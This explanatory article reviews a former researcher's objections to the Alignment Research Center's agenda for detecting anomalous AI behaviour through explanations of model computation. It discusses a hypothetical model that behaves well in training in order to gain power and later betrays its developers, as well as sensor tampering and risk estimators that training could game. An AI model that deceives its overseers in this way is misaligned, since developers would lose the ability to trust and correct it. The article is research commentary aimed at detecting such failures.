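David Matolcsi worked as a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for just over a year, and he explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plan.

He worries that harmless new events will constantly cause false alarms. He expects one whenever a robber uses a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only for stranger events. He adds that this disagreement may not be meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

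Matolcsi also doubts the remedy based on agreement between sensors. As he understood it, the idea was that half-finished tampering leaves the sensors with conflicting readings, whereas half-finished protection leaves them agreeing that the diamond is either safe or gone. But suppose a robber tries to tamper with the sensors and an honest AI defends them. If we delete half of the AI's actions, the robber reaches half of the sensors and the readings conflict, so the honest plan looks like tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this problem and has no solution.

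Matolcsi objects that a model that secretly wants power might behave well in training because that helps it gain power, and later betray its developers for the same reason. An explanation at that level of detail would not distinguish the two cases. Christiano answered in 2022 that a more detailed explanation would. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed, but in a betrayal that decision changes. Matolcsi accepts that some level of detail may catch betrayals without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believed that such a level must exist.

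ARC often studied a simpler problem called safe distillation. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes it as a variant for cases where we have a formal specification of what we want to know. For example, a slow but trusted model might define the right answer, and the task would be to notice when a fast, untrusted model gives a different one. The specification settles what counts as an anomaly. But Matolcsi points out that a fast chess network and an exhaustive search of all possible games can choose the same move while having no recognisable steps in common. He cannot see how anyone would explain their agreement by matching their parts. He expects the explanation to rely on observed regularities instead, which would bring back the problem of correlations without causes.

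Some gaps were more basic. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, he recalls that outsiders usually took only minutes to reach questions he couldn't answer. They asked what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument is.

Christiano replied in 2026, in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, that ARC had much clearer answers than in 2025. He wrote that the distinction between learning facts about the data and testing the network's own calculations had become fairly clear, though it still needed work. ARC can therefore first try to explain purely computational systems, which contain no facts about the outside world. If it fails there, it can't blame unexplained regularities in the data.

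This reply concerns finding explanations more than using them to detect anomalies. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divided ARC's plan into defining explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular output happened because of them. ARC considered finding them the main technical risk and expected significant progress on the other two within six months. But in a 2026 account, an ARC researcher reports that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

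He lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and notes that Matolcsi's critique came before much of what ARC now considers central. ARC now hopes to use explanations built during training to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to reduce that estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says he still believes explanations could help define goals in terms of the causes of what we observe. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

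An outside critic, commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, suggested a less ambitious programme of improving and testing the assumptions people make when they analyse a model statistically, which might also produce new detectors. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since it started working on heuristic explanations.

Errors in the explanation would be more serious under the newer plan. A detector that leaves out a mechanism misses the cases where that mechanism operates. But if developers train a model to lower an estimated risk, and the estimate leaves out a mechanism, training can lower the estimate without reducing the danger. ARC's researcher therefore says that the estimator must be robust even when the model's weights have been optimised against it, which is a stricter requirement than being accurate for random networks.
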